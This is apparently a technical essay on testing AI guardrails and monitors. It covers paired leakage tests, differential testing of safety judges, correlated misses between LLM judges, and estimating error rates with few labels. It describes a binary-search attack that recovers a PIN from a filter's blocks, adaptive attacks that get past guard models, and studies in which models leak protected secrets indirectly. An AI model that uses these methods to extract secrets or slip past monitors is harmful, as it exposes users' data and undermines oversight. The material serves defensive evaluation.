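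√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.03

The observed difference is 3.3 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference is about 4 to 16 points. The tester can conclude that the note affects the filtered replies if nothing else changed.

That condition needs checking. If the tester runs all the closure cases on Monday and all the expansion cases on Tuesday, an update to the model between the two days could produce the same difference. Alternating between the two notes avoids this. The tester can also compare two batches with the same note, which should differ only by chance.

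The tester also has to choose in advance which feature to count, because some features on a long list would differ between the runs by chance. A tester who does not know what to look for can search half of the replies for a feature that differs, then test it on the other half.

A single reply gives the observer little information. If both notes are equally likely, the best strategy is to guess closure when the reply advises waiting and expansion otherwise, which is right 55% of the time. An observer who collects 50 replies and guesses closure if at least five advise waiting is right about 89% of the time, so the harm depends on how many times the observer can ask.

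Finding no difference would have been weak evidence of safety. With 200 replies per note, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 13%, but only about a 13% chance if the rates are 5% and 7%. The result would also have applied only to this question, these two notes and this feature.

*ContextLeak* (2025) compares runs with and without a planted string. To make the test more sensitive, a language model repeatedly rewrites the question so that the output better reveals whether the string was there.

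### Secrets that nobody states

A model can reveal a lot about a secret and still pass every string match. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word didn't appear in any of the stories, but when it was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

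A second model then read two stories and guessed which one went with a given word. It was right 79% of the time on stories by Llama 4 and 78% on those by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for random guessing. These differences are large, but they are probably less statistically significant than reported, because the 420 guesses per model include four questions about each pair of words and so are not independent. Short jokes revealed nothing, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

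When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most of the models wrote text so unrelated to it that the guesser did worse than chance. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time, so someone who reversed its guesses would have been right 91% of the time. Holtzman and West used two-sided tests. A one-sided test, which looks only for results above chance, would have missed this effect.

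Fairoze and colleagues found the same kind of avoidance with numbers. They gave eight commercial models a random number to protect and asked for unrelated outputs. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then trained small decoders on outputs produced with known secrets and tested them on outputs produced with new ones. For four-digit numbers, the decoders did best on Claude Opus 4.6, recovering the exact number 82% of the time, compared with 0.01% by chance. The researchers attribute this mainly to suppression, in which a model systematically avoids the value it has to protect.

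The 82% comes from the best combination of prompts and decoder, so it is probably somewhat high. The attacker also has to know the number's length and collect many outputs from the same model beforehand. Two of the eight models never leaked numbers of four or more digits at a rate above chance. Even so, the method can detect leaks that a text-only filter will probably miss.

In another test, the researchers tried to infer facts about users, such as health conditions, from routine messages by Claude Opus 4.6. A language model acting as judge detected 8.2% of the true facts, with a 2.4% false-positive rate. Even a classifier trained on Opus 4.6's outputs detected only 14.0% at the same false-positive rate.

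### When a block gives away the secret

A filter can remove every revealing reply and still disclose the secret through what it blocks. In the factory example, suppose that before filtering, 60 of the 200 drafts written with the closure note advised waiting, compared with 10 of the 200 written with the expansion note. The filter blocked 30 of the 60 and none of the 10.

| What the observer sees | Closure note | Expansion note |
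|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait | 30 | 10 |
| Blocked reply | 30 | 0 |
| Anything else | 140 | 190 |

The filter reduced the difference in the rate of advice to wait from 25 percentage points to 10. But an observer who treats both advice to wait and a block as signs of closure will still guess right 62.5% of the time, the same as without the filter. A block is stronger evidence than the advice because, in these runs, it happened only with the closure note.

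An attacker can exploit this. Suppose a filter blocks any reply containing a customer's four-digit PIN. The attacker asks the assistant to list half of the 10,000 possible PINs, and a block reveals that the right one is on the list. By halving the remaining candidates each time, the attacker can find the PIN in at most 14 requests, although no reply that passes the filter contains it.

Feng and Stiller point out that a reliable filter can replace every output that meets a given definition of a leak with a fixed safe reply, which guarantees that no final output meets that definition. This attack still works because the attacker can recognise the replacement. Clarkson and Schneider note a similar gap in definitions of security that ignore whether a program finishes, because a program can satisfy them and still leak information by failing to finish. A paired test has this gap if the tester discards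 blocked runs instead of counting them as outputs.

### When the answer should depend on the secret

Noninterference is often too strict for a useful assistant. If a customer asks whether they can afford a payment, the answer should depend on their balance. A paired test that changed the balance would show a difference that is not a fault.

The tester can instead change something that should not affect this user's answer, such as another customer's balance. Any reliable difference in the answer is then a leak. The tester still has to decide which information each user may affect or receive, but can do so once for a whole class of questions rather than labelling every reply.

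Sometimes a user is allowed to see a summary of confidential data but not the data itself. Suppose an assistant is allowed to tell managers the average salary of a three-person team. The tester can run the same query once with salaries of £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, and once with salaries of £45,000, £50,000 and £55,000. The average is £50,000 in both runs, so an answer that gives only the average should not change.

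This test can still pass when the permitted answer reveals too much. On a team of two, for example, either person can calculate the other's salary from the average and their own. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave such inferences from authorised information outside their model, so the operator has to prevent them by deciding which summaries are safe to release.

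## Differential testing: what disagreement between guardrails shows

Differential testing runs the same input through different guardrails, whereas a paired leakage test runs one system with two different secrets.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL used the technique to test compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. They generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. If a compiler crashed or ran forever, or if the translated programs produced different outputs, the engineers had a possible bug to investigate. They did not need to know the correct output in advance. They found that one compiler treated the number 1.1 as false, although C treats every number except zero as true.

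Testers can compare guardrails the same way they compare compilers. A company choosing between two vendors' injection filters could run a month of email through both. A developer could run an updated filter on the same inputs as the current one. An operator whose agents can delete files could compare hand-written rules with a language model that judges each action. In each case, the tester reviews only the inputs on which the two verdicts differ.

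### When a disagreement is an error

If two guardrails enforce the same policy but give opposite verdicts on the same input, exactly one of them is wrong. Two filters that disagree on 400 of 100,000 emails have therefore made at least 400 errors between them. This reasoning fails if their policies differ.

Suppose two leakage filters are both meant to block personal data. The first defines it as anything about an identifiable person, including a work email address. The second includes only details that people usually keep private, such as home addresses and medical conditions. A shop's assistant drafts a reply that gives a customer the complaints manager's work email address. The first filter blocks the draft and the second allows it, each correctly applying its own definition. The disagreement shows that the definitions differ, but not that either filter is faulty.

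Both definitions cover another customer's home address, so a filter that allows a draft containing one has made a mistake. The tester can still compare the two filters on cases like this, where both policies require the same verdict.

DIGITAL's engineers had a similar problem, because the C standard allows compilers to produce different results for some programs. When two outputs differed, the engineers ran the program again with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the standard's rules. Few guardrail policies are precise enough for this kind of automatic check.

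*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared two automatic safety judges, one based on the model Qwen and the other Meta's Llama Guard 3, on 5,040 outputs from six models. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.42 on one model's outputs to −0.24, below chance, on another's. The paper attributes this partly to a difference in scope. The Qwen judge was supposed to flag only replies that supplied the harmful content a user had requested, while Llama Guard 3 flagged any reply that touched on dangerous content.

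In the disagreements the researchers inspected, the Qwen judge flagged general explanations, such as how lock-picking works, and Llama Guard allowed them, even though those definitions suggest that Llama Guard would flag more. A tester therefore has to read some of the disagreements as well as the two policies.

Guardrails can disagree often even when their policies look alike. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between safety judges, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for one pair and just under 0.5 for the other pairs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that how much the judges disagreed also depended on which aspect of safety they were assessing.

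### Sorting the disagreements

DIGITAL's system first sorted failures into crashes, endless loops and differing outputs. It then shortened each test program by deleting or simplifying parts, as long as the failure remained. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, and often took more than 10,000 compilations. Finally, a person removed duplicates, since random tests keep triggering the same bug until someone fixes it.

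Guardrail testers can likewise begin by setting aside crashes and timeouts and grouping nearly identical texts. Shortening the texts is riskier. Deleting sentences from an email can reveal which words cause the disagreement, but it can also remove the sentence that made the email an attack. The reviewer should use the short version to find the cause and the original to decide which filter was right. Each remaining disagreement is an error by one filter, a difference in policy, or a case too ambiguous to settle.

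Most of these errors will be false alarms if attacks are rare. Take the earlier example of a million inputs that include 100 attacks, and suppose two filters each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 19,800 harmless inputs and 18 attacks. The reviewer will have to read about 20,000 inputs instead of a million, but will find only about one missed attack per 1,100 disagreements.

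With three or more guardrails, assuming that the majority is right could save the tester time, but it would penalise a filter that was the only one to detect a new kind of attack. McKeeman suggests this rule for rating competing compilers, whose developers can fix the failures or prove the majority wrong.

### Comparing two versions of one filter

*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) reports a survey of 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams compare versions of their software. An engineer runs the old and new versions on the same data, often a sample from real use, and checks that every difference is expected or explainable. The engineers use the old version as the standard because they assume it works.

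Two versions of a filter usually enforce the same policy, so a difference between their decisions is easier to interpret than one between two vendors' products. But the comparison detects only changes, which may be improvements or new faults, and misses faults that both versions share. If a filter has never recognised paraphrased attacks, both versions will allow them, and the fault could go undetected through any number of such comparisons.

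Differences can also appear when nobody has changed the guardrail. The engineers at Google complained that results varied between runs, and language-model judges have the same problem. Yang, who tested rules and language-model judges on agents' actions, had three judges assess about 100 actions in batches of ten and then one at a time. Between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed. A tester should therefore compare two runs of the old version before comparing the old version with the new one.

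The provider may even supply a different model than the tester requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection but 32% in another. A tester who had not recorded this field could therefore have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between kinds of action.

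Test conditions matter too. In two runs recorded as using the same version of Claude Sonnet, the judge raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in the first run and 76 in the second. The runs used different instructions and delivered the test cases differently, and the provider had confirmed the model version only for the second.

### Errors that programs share

Two guardrails have a joint miss when both allow the same attack, and comparing them then produces no disagreement to review. If each guardrail misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, they will jointly miss only 1%, and comparing them will reveal 90% of each one's misses.

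Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on ordinary software in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases and checked the outputs against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

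Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests. This actually happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier projects that accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it.

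Comparing the students' programs could still have exposed some of the joint failures, because each program produced 241 results per test and two programs could fail the same test with different results. If guardrails can only allow or block, two that are wrong about the same input always give the same verdict, so comparing them can't expose the failure.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Redundancy still helped, as a single program failed in 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed in 131.

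### Rules and judges for agents' actions

Yang's study, published in October 2026, measured joint misses among guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Of its 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should be blocked and 379 allowed. The other 180 deserved a warning and did not count towards either error rate. The guardrails were a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. No attacker adapted the actions to get past the guardrails.

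A guardrail could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. On the 560 dangerous actions, allowing and warning both counted as misses. In the following figures, sending an action for review counts as a catch.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the dangerous actions (10.5%). They both missed 29 of the same actions, whereas independent errors would have produced about six shared misses. The rules missed 75 (13.4%) and shared seven misses with Opus, close to the eight expected if their errors were independent.

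| Guardrails compared | Only the first missed | Only the second missed | Both missed | Joint misses as a share of all actions that either missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 30 | 30 | 29 | 29 ÷ 89 = 33% |
| Rules and Opus | 68 | 52 | 7 | 7 ÷ 127 = 5.5% |

A tester who compared the two judges would therefore see no disagreement on about a third of the dangerous actions that at least one of them missed. For the rules and Opus, the share is about one in 18. Of Opus's 59 misses, comparison with Haiku would reveal 30, and comparison with the rules would reveal 52.

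Both percentages are uncertain because the counts are small. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 23–43% for the two judges and 2–11% for the rules and Opus. The tester also needs labels to calculate these shares, because the tester can't tell from the verdicts alone which agreements are joint misses. Without labels, any estimate of the error rates requires assumptions about how the errors are related.

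Rules are a poor choice for comparison when they miss most of the attacks. Yang also tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky code snippets collected by another team. If requests for review count as misses, the rules missed 431 snippets and the best judge missed 336. Those misses total 767, which is 209 more than the number of snippets, so at least 209 snippets got past both. Comparing the two would therefore overlook at least 37% of the snippets that either one missed.

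An adaptive attacker who sends only actions that neither guardrail blocks would cause no disagreements, no matter how independent the guardrails' errors were in earlier tests.

### Counting equivalent independent layers

Yang expresses the overlap as the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. If each layer independently missed a share g of attacks, n layers would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P gives

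n = ln P ÷ ln g

If the guardrails have different miss rates, g is the geometric mean of those rates, which for two guardrails is the square root of their product.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5% and P is 5.2%, so the two judges are equivalent to n = 1.32 independent layers. For the rules and Opus, g is 11.9% and P is 1.25%, so n is 2.06. This is above two because they shared slightly fewer misses than two independent guardrails would. But with only seven joint misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48.

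If two guardrails have the same miss rate and miss exactly the same attacks, n is 1. If their miss rates differ, the minimum n is higher, because they cannot share more misses than the better one makes. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet scored 1.57, higher than Haiku and Opus, but they would have scored 1.41 even with complete overlap.

Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules paired with one judge were equivalent to between 1.80 and 2.13. Using a judge from a different company made little difference. Pairing a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with each of the other four gave the equivalent of between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

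The evidence does not establish that the rules and judges are independent. Yang set limits in advance on how closely related their errors could be and still count as independent, and the data did not show that any pair met the main limit. The outside collection, where the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions, also had too few cases to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

A high n also doesn't mean that a stack protects well, since two independent guardrails can both have high miss rates. A guardrail's own recall is also a poor guide to how much protection it adds. For example, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but blocked no dangerous action that any group of three judges had missed.

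### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review, while the other judges each referred between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5's miss rate is 1.4% (8 actions) if these referrals count as catches and 9.8% (55 actions) if they count as misses.

How requests for review are counted also changes how many misses a comparison appears to reveal. If they count as catches, GPT-5.5 and Haiku both missed six actions, about 10% of those that at least one of them missed. If they count as misses, both models missed 31 actions, or 31%.

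Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by this choice, but most of them changed only in strength. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three judges all missed, but eight of these were requests for review. The advantage of using judges from different vendors also shrank by about half.

The requests count almost as catches if a person reviews them promptly and usually decides correctly, but as misses if nobody reads them and the action goes ahead. The study had no human reviewers, so it could not measure how often reviewers would have stopped the action.

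### Safeguards that agree because they do nothing

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, from August 2026, examined seven safeguards against jailbreaks. In one test, all seven received the same 800 prompts, which were disguised versions of 100 harmful requests. Two of the safeguards, a filter that looks for improbable wording and a classifier that reads activations in the model's early layers, blocked none of the prompts. Comparing these two would have revealed no disagreements, even though the unprotected model gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the prompts.

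A separate guard model blocked 786 of the 800, so comparing it with either of the inactive safeguards would have exposed the problem immediately. But this guard model was less reliable when attackers adapted their prompts to get past it. A program that recombined stock sentences succeeded in 3% of attempts, and a language model that rewrote the request succeeded in 19%, despite using about a thirtieth as many trial prompts.

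Safeguards can share false alarms as well as misses. The researchers gave each safeguard 100 harmless prompts and counted a refusal whenever the safeguard blocked the prompt or the model declined to answer. The seven safeguards' refusal rates ranged from 8% to 39%. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts, compared with 81 expected if the refusals had been independent.

Part of this overlap came from the model, which refused eight of the prompts with no safeguard in place. If those eight are among the refusals counted for every safeguard, and the other refusals are independent, the expected total is about 68 instead of 81. The model's own refusals would then explain more than half of the gap between 81 and 60.

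When the researchers ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that it had answered when each safeguard ran alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so they can affect how the model and the other safeguards respond. A tester who compares the safeguards one at a time would miss those 23 refusals.

### Hard cases or shared design

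Guardrails could miss the same attacks because those attacks are hard for any guardrail to recognise, or because the guardrails have similar designs and training. Replacing one guardrail with a very different one should help an operator much more in the second case.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains the first possibility with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for independently written programs. Let a and b be the chances that two guardrails miss a particular attack. Even if chance alone decides whether each one misses it, their joint miss rate across all attacks is

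average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when attacks that are harder for one guardrail also tend to be harder for the other. Suppose two guardrails catch every easy attack and each independently misses half of the hard ones. If a fifth of attacks are hard, each guardrail misses 10% of all attacks. A quarter of the hard attacks, or 5% of all attacks, get past both. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1%.

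Shared training could produce the same figures. Suppose all attacks are equally hard in themselves, but both judges learned to miss the same 4.7% of them, and each independently misses 5.6% of the rest. Each judge would again miss 10% of attacks, and both would miss the same 5%. Haiku and Opus had almost exactly these rates, so their miss counts fit either explanation.

Both studies tried to separate the explanations by measuring how hard each case was. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured difficulty by the share of attacks that succeeded against the unprotected model. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation between their failures by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On a second model, which resisted more attacks, the reduction was only 34%.

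The researchers had attacked each safeguard separately, so they also checked how often an attack succeeds on the same requests when it is simply run twice on the same target. Two runs against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that. The safeguards' failures were related, but the researchers could not show that the safeguards' designs were the reason.

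Yang measured difficulty by how many of the other guardrails missed the same action. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which guardrails were used to measure it and how requests for review were counted. This measure cannot fully separate the two explanations either, because if all the judges learned the same blind spot, the actions in it would also look hard.

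Yang also checked whether two judges tended to miss the same disguised commands, such as encoded ones. Both judges missed these less often than they missed other dangerous actions. This is evidence against a shared weakness for disguised commands in particular, but it rests on at most three joint misses per pair.

Sometimes the shared design is known. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compared several ways of flagging faulty runs by AI agents. One was a monitor trained on a test oracle's verdicts. The monitor and the oracle disagreed on 20% of runs, compared with 50% expected if their verdicts were unrelated. A separate rule checker disagreed with the oracle on 47%, close to its own expected rate of 50%. The monitor may have agreed more often because it had learned to recognise real failures, but it would also have learned any consistent mistakes in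 the oracle's verdicts. The same applies to a filter trained on another filter's output.

A shared specification can also cause errors. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults they examined came from an unclear specification. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to their coding agents and traced many of the joint failures to ambiguous or especially difficult parts of it.

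The written policy acts as the specification for two language-model judges. Giving both judges the same policy makes their disagreements easier to interpret as errors. But if a sentence in the policy is ambiguous, both may misread it in the same way and agree on the wrong verdict.

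## Estimating error rates from agreement and a few labels

Comparing two filters reveals attacks that one of them misses, but not how many both miss. The tester can count the inputs that both filters blocked, that only one blocked and that neither blocked. Statistical methods can estimate miss rates from these counts without labels, but they rely on assumptions about how the filters' errors are related.

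### Counting equations and unknowns

Suppose two filters read the same 10,000 emails. Both block 60, each blocks 40 that the other allows, and both allow the remaining 9,860. These counts are consistent with very different error rates, even if the filters' errors are independent.

| | If recall is 60% | If recall is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the 10,000 emails | 167 | 60 |
| False-positive rate of each filter | 0% | 0.4% |
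| Attacks that both filters miss | 27 | 0 |

The tester has too few counts to choose between these possibilities. The four counts add up to 10,000, so only three of them are independent, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence of attacks, and each filter's miss rate and false-positive rate.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solved this problem for medical tests by using two populations with different prevalences. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three counts but only one unknown, its prevalence. In general, R tests on S populations give (2ᴿ − 1) × S independent counts and 2R + S unknowns.

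| Design | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters, one stream of traffic | 3 | 5 |
| Two filters, two streams | 6 | 6 |
| Three filters, one stream | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% for one test and 3.1% for the other. These miss rates agree well with the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, although those patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data.

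The equations have a second, mirror-image solution, in which 97.3% of the schoolchildren have tuberculosis and the first test misses 99.3% of cases. The tester has to reject this solution using outside knowledge, such as the assumption that the tests do better than guessing.

### Assumptions about the filters

The method assumes that the two tests make independent errors given the patient's true condition. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. With six counts and six unknowns, the model can usually fit the data exactly, so a good fit is not evidence that the errors are independent.

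The assumption of constant error rates is also doubtful for filters. An operator could treat email from strangers and email from colleagues as two streams. Their prevalences need to differ substantially, because the method can perform very poorly when prevalences are similar (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*). But streams with different prevalences probably also contain different kinds of text, and Biswas's tests showed that this can change a filter's error rates.

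Rare attacks make the estimates even more fragile. In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 attacks, two independent filters with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would block the same 81 attacks and about 100 of the same harmless inputs. If the same unusual but harmless texts set off both filters, the overlap could include 1,000 harmless inputs instead of 100. A model that assumes independence would probably count many of these as attacks.

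When attacks are known to be rare, a filter's false-positive rate can be estimated from the share of all inputs it blocks, without agreement data or labels. One filter in the example blocks 1.009% of inputs, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The miss rate has no equally simple estimate, because no natural stream of traffic consists almost entirely of attacks.

### Three or more filters

A third filter can help distinguish between the two possibilities in the table of 10,000 emails. If the emails that only one filter blocked are attacks, a third filter with 60% recall should block many of them. If they are harmless, it should block almost none.

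Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general method for estimating the error rates of several observers when the true answers are unavailable. It starts with a guess at the prevalence and error rates, then repeats two steps:

1. Use the current rates to calculate the probability that each item is an attack.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the prevalence and every filter's error rates.

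Suppose the current guess is that 10% of items are attacks, and that each of three filters misses 20% of attacks and blocks 10% of harmless items. If two filters block an item and the third allows it, the probability that it is an attack is

(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 61%.

The second step counts this item as 0.61 of a miss by the third filter and 0.39 of a false alarm by each of the other two. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. An attack that all three filters allow gets a very low probability, so the method counts it as almost entirely harmless.

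### Estimating joint misses from reviewed alarms

If a person reviews every alarm, the tester can discard the false ones and estimate only the misses. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers the same situation in medicine, where doctors seek confirmation only for people with at least one positive test.

Suppose the reviewers confirm that a attacks got past the second filter but not the first, b got past the first but not the second, and both filters caught c. The first filter therefore caught c of the b + c attacks that the second caught. If it caught the same share of the attacks that the second missed, the number of joint misses is

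d = a × b ÷ c.

This is a capture-recapture estimate. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from the number of marked animals in a second catch.

Yang's study of guardrails for agents' actions provides a check because its 560 dangerous actions are labeled. In the table, a request for human review counts as a catch.

| Guardrails | Only the first missed | Only the second missed | Both caught | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
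|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 30 | 30 | 471 | 1.9 | 29 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10 | 46 | 455 | 1.0 | 49 |
| Rules and Opus | 68 | 52 | 433 | 8.2 | 7 |

The estimate is close for the rules paired with Opus but far too low for both pairs of language-model judges. A tester who used the estimate to choose the pair with the fewest joint misses would pick Opus and Sonnet, which actually had the most.

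The estimate fails for the judges because it assumes that one judge's miss rate is the same whether or not the other judge caught the action. Haiku missed 6% of the actions that Opus caught, but 49% of those that Opus missed. Haiku's true miss rate was 10.5%, but a tester without labels could calculate only the 6%, because they never see the actions that both judges missed.

Shared errors therefore make filters look better than they are. In the extreme case, a tester compares two copies of one filter that misses half of all attacks. Neither copy catches anything the other misses, so a and b are zero. The method predicts no joint misses and gives each copy a recall of 100%.

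The good result for the rules and Opus may be partly luck. It combines three collections of actions, and in one of them the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions while Opus missed almost none. Combining them can hide an overlap between their misses in the other collections. Yang's analysis, which allows for differences between collections, implies about 2.2 times as many joint misses as the formula predicts, but that figure is uncertain and the data are also consistent with independence.

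A tester could add unknowns to the model to represent shared errors, but Lewis and Torgerson point out that each one requires another independent count. Four filters on one stream give 15 counts and nine basic unknowns, leaving six counts spare. But the filters form six pairs, and each pair may share both misses and false alarms, which adds 12 unknowns. Five filters give 31 counts and 31 unknowns, if the sharing within pairs explains any errors shared by three or more filters. Even then, *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* warns that enough counts do not guarantee a unique solution.

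Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing counts. For example, a tester might know from earlier reviews that a filter's false-positive rate is close to 1%. Lewis and Torgerson stress that the tester must be able to justify such assumptions, because they can strongly influence the results.

### What agreement and disagreement can rule out

A tester can work out which error rates are logically possible without assuming independence. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) starts with one classifier and 1,000 items. Before the tester sees any verdicts, the numbers of attacks, correctly judged attacks and correctly judged harmless items can combine in 167,668,501 ways. Counting how many items the classifier put in each category reduces this to at most about 250,000.

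We can learn little about recall from this reduction. If a filter blocks 10 of 1,000 emails, between 0 and 10 of the blocked emails could be attacks, as could between 0 and 990 of the allowed ones. That leaves 11 × 991, or 10,901, combinations, in which recall ranges from 0% to 100%.

Adding a second filter can rule out more error rates. Suppose the first filter blocks 50 of the 1,000 emails, and the second blocks only 10, all of them among those 50. The operator requires each filter to catch at least 80% of attacks and to block at most 1% of harmless emails. If the second filter meets this standard, there are at most 12 attacks, because the 10 emails it blocked must include at least 80% of them. At least 38 of the first filter's alarms are then false, so its false-positive rate is at least 3.8%. At least one filter therefore fails the standard, whatever the correct verdicts are and however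 the filters' errors are related.

The tester still cannot tell which filter failed. If the 40 disputed emails are attacks, the second filter misses most attacks, and if they are harmless, the first raises too many false alarms. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes automating this kind of check to monitor judges without labels. An alarm goes off only when no possible set of correct answers would let every judge meet the standard, so it should never be false.

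The paper's principle is sound, but its own example doesn't support its conclusion. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing A, B or a tie for each. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they cannot both be right more than half the time for each of the three labels. But the published counts allow this if the correct answers are A for five pairs, B for 15 and a tie for five. One grader could then be right on 80% of the A pairs, 67% of the B pairs and 100% of the ties, and the other on 80%, 100% and 60%.

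Agreement rules out much less than disagreement does. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes that if two experts agree completely, no evaluation of them can be excluded. They could both be perfect or both be wrong about everything. The alarm can therefore reveal some bad filters, but it cannot show that filters are good or detect misses they all share.

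### Why the sample must include items that every filter passed

A tester can avoid assumptions about shared errors by labelling a sample of live traffic. Labelling only the alarms shows how many of them are real, but not how many attacks the filters missed. If an adaptive attacker sends only attacks that pass every filter, none of those attacks would appear in a sample of alarms.

Suppose a filter reads the million inputs from the earlier example. It catches 90 attacks and passes 989,911 inputs, 10 of which are attacks. If the tester labels 3,000 random passed inputs and finds no attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of passed inputs that are attacks, or about 990 missed attacks. The filter's recall could still be as low as 8%.

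To show that recall is at least 80%, the tester would need to check about 132,000 passed inputs and find no attacks. A sample that large would probably include at least one of the 10 attacks the guardrail missed, so the tester would often fail to show this.

The requirement is higher if the labeller misses some attacks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for flaws in tests of AI agents. Ruling out a flaw rate above 5% takes about 60 clean transcripts with a perfect grader, about 75 if human graders detect 80% of flaws, and about 120 if an automated scanner detects half.

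### Choosing which items to label

Random sampling gives every item the same chance of selection, so most labels go to ordinary, harmless inputs. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, such as alarms and passed inputs, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. With 2,000 labels, the tester in the example could expect the following.

| Sample | Labels | Attacks expected in the sample | Number of attacks each one represents |
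|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all traffic | 2,000 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Stratified, from the alarms | 1,000 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Stratified, from the passed inputs | 1,000 | 0.01 | 990 |

Stratification gives a useful estimate of how many alarms are real, but it barely helps estimate how many attacks were missed. The tester has a 99% chance of estimating zero missed attacks and a 1% chance of estimating 990 or more. Over many samples, these estimates average out to the correct figure of 10, but no single sample would give an estimate close to that.

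Importance sampling instead gives each item its own chance of selection, usually higher for items that seem likely to be errors. The tester then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected, so an item 10 times as likely to be selected as another counts a tenth as much.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared these methods on six datasets, measuring how much each reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate relative to random sampling. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, combining stratified and importance sampling reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about nine. Random sampling would therefore have needed roughly nine times as many labels for the same precision.

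The gains were much smaller on some other datasets. With 50 labels on breast cancer data, importance sampling alone had an efficiency of 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method had 1.65. The scores that guided importance sampling poorly matched the classifier's errors. On another dataset, importance sampling alone had an efficiency of 3.44, better than the combined method's 2.20.

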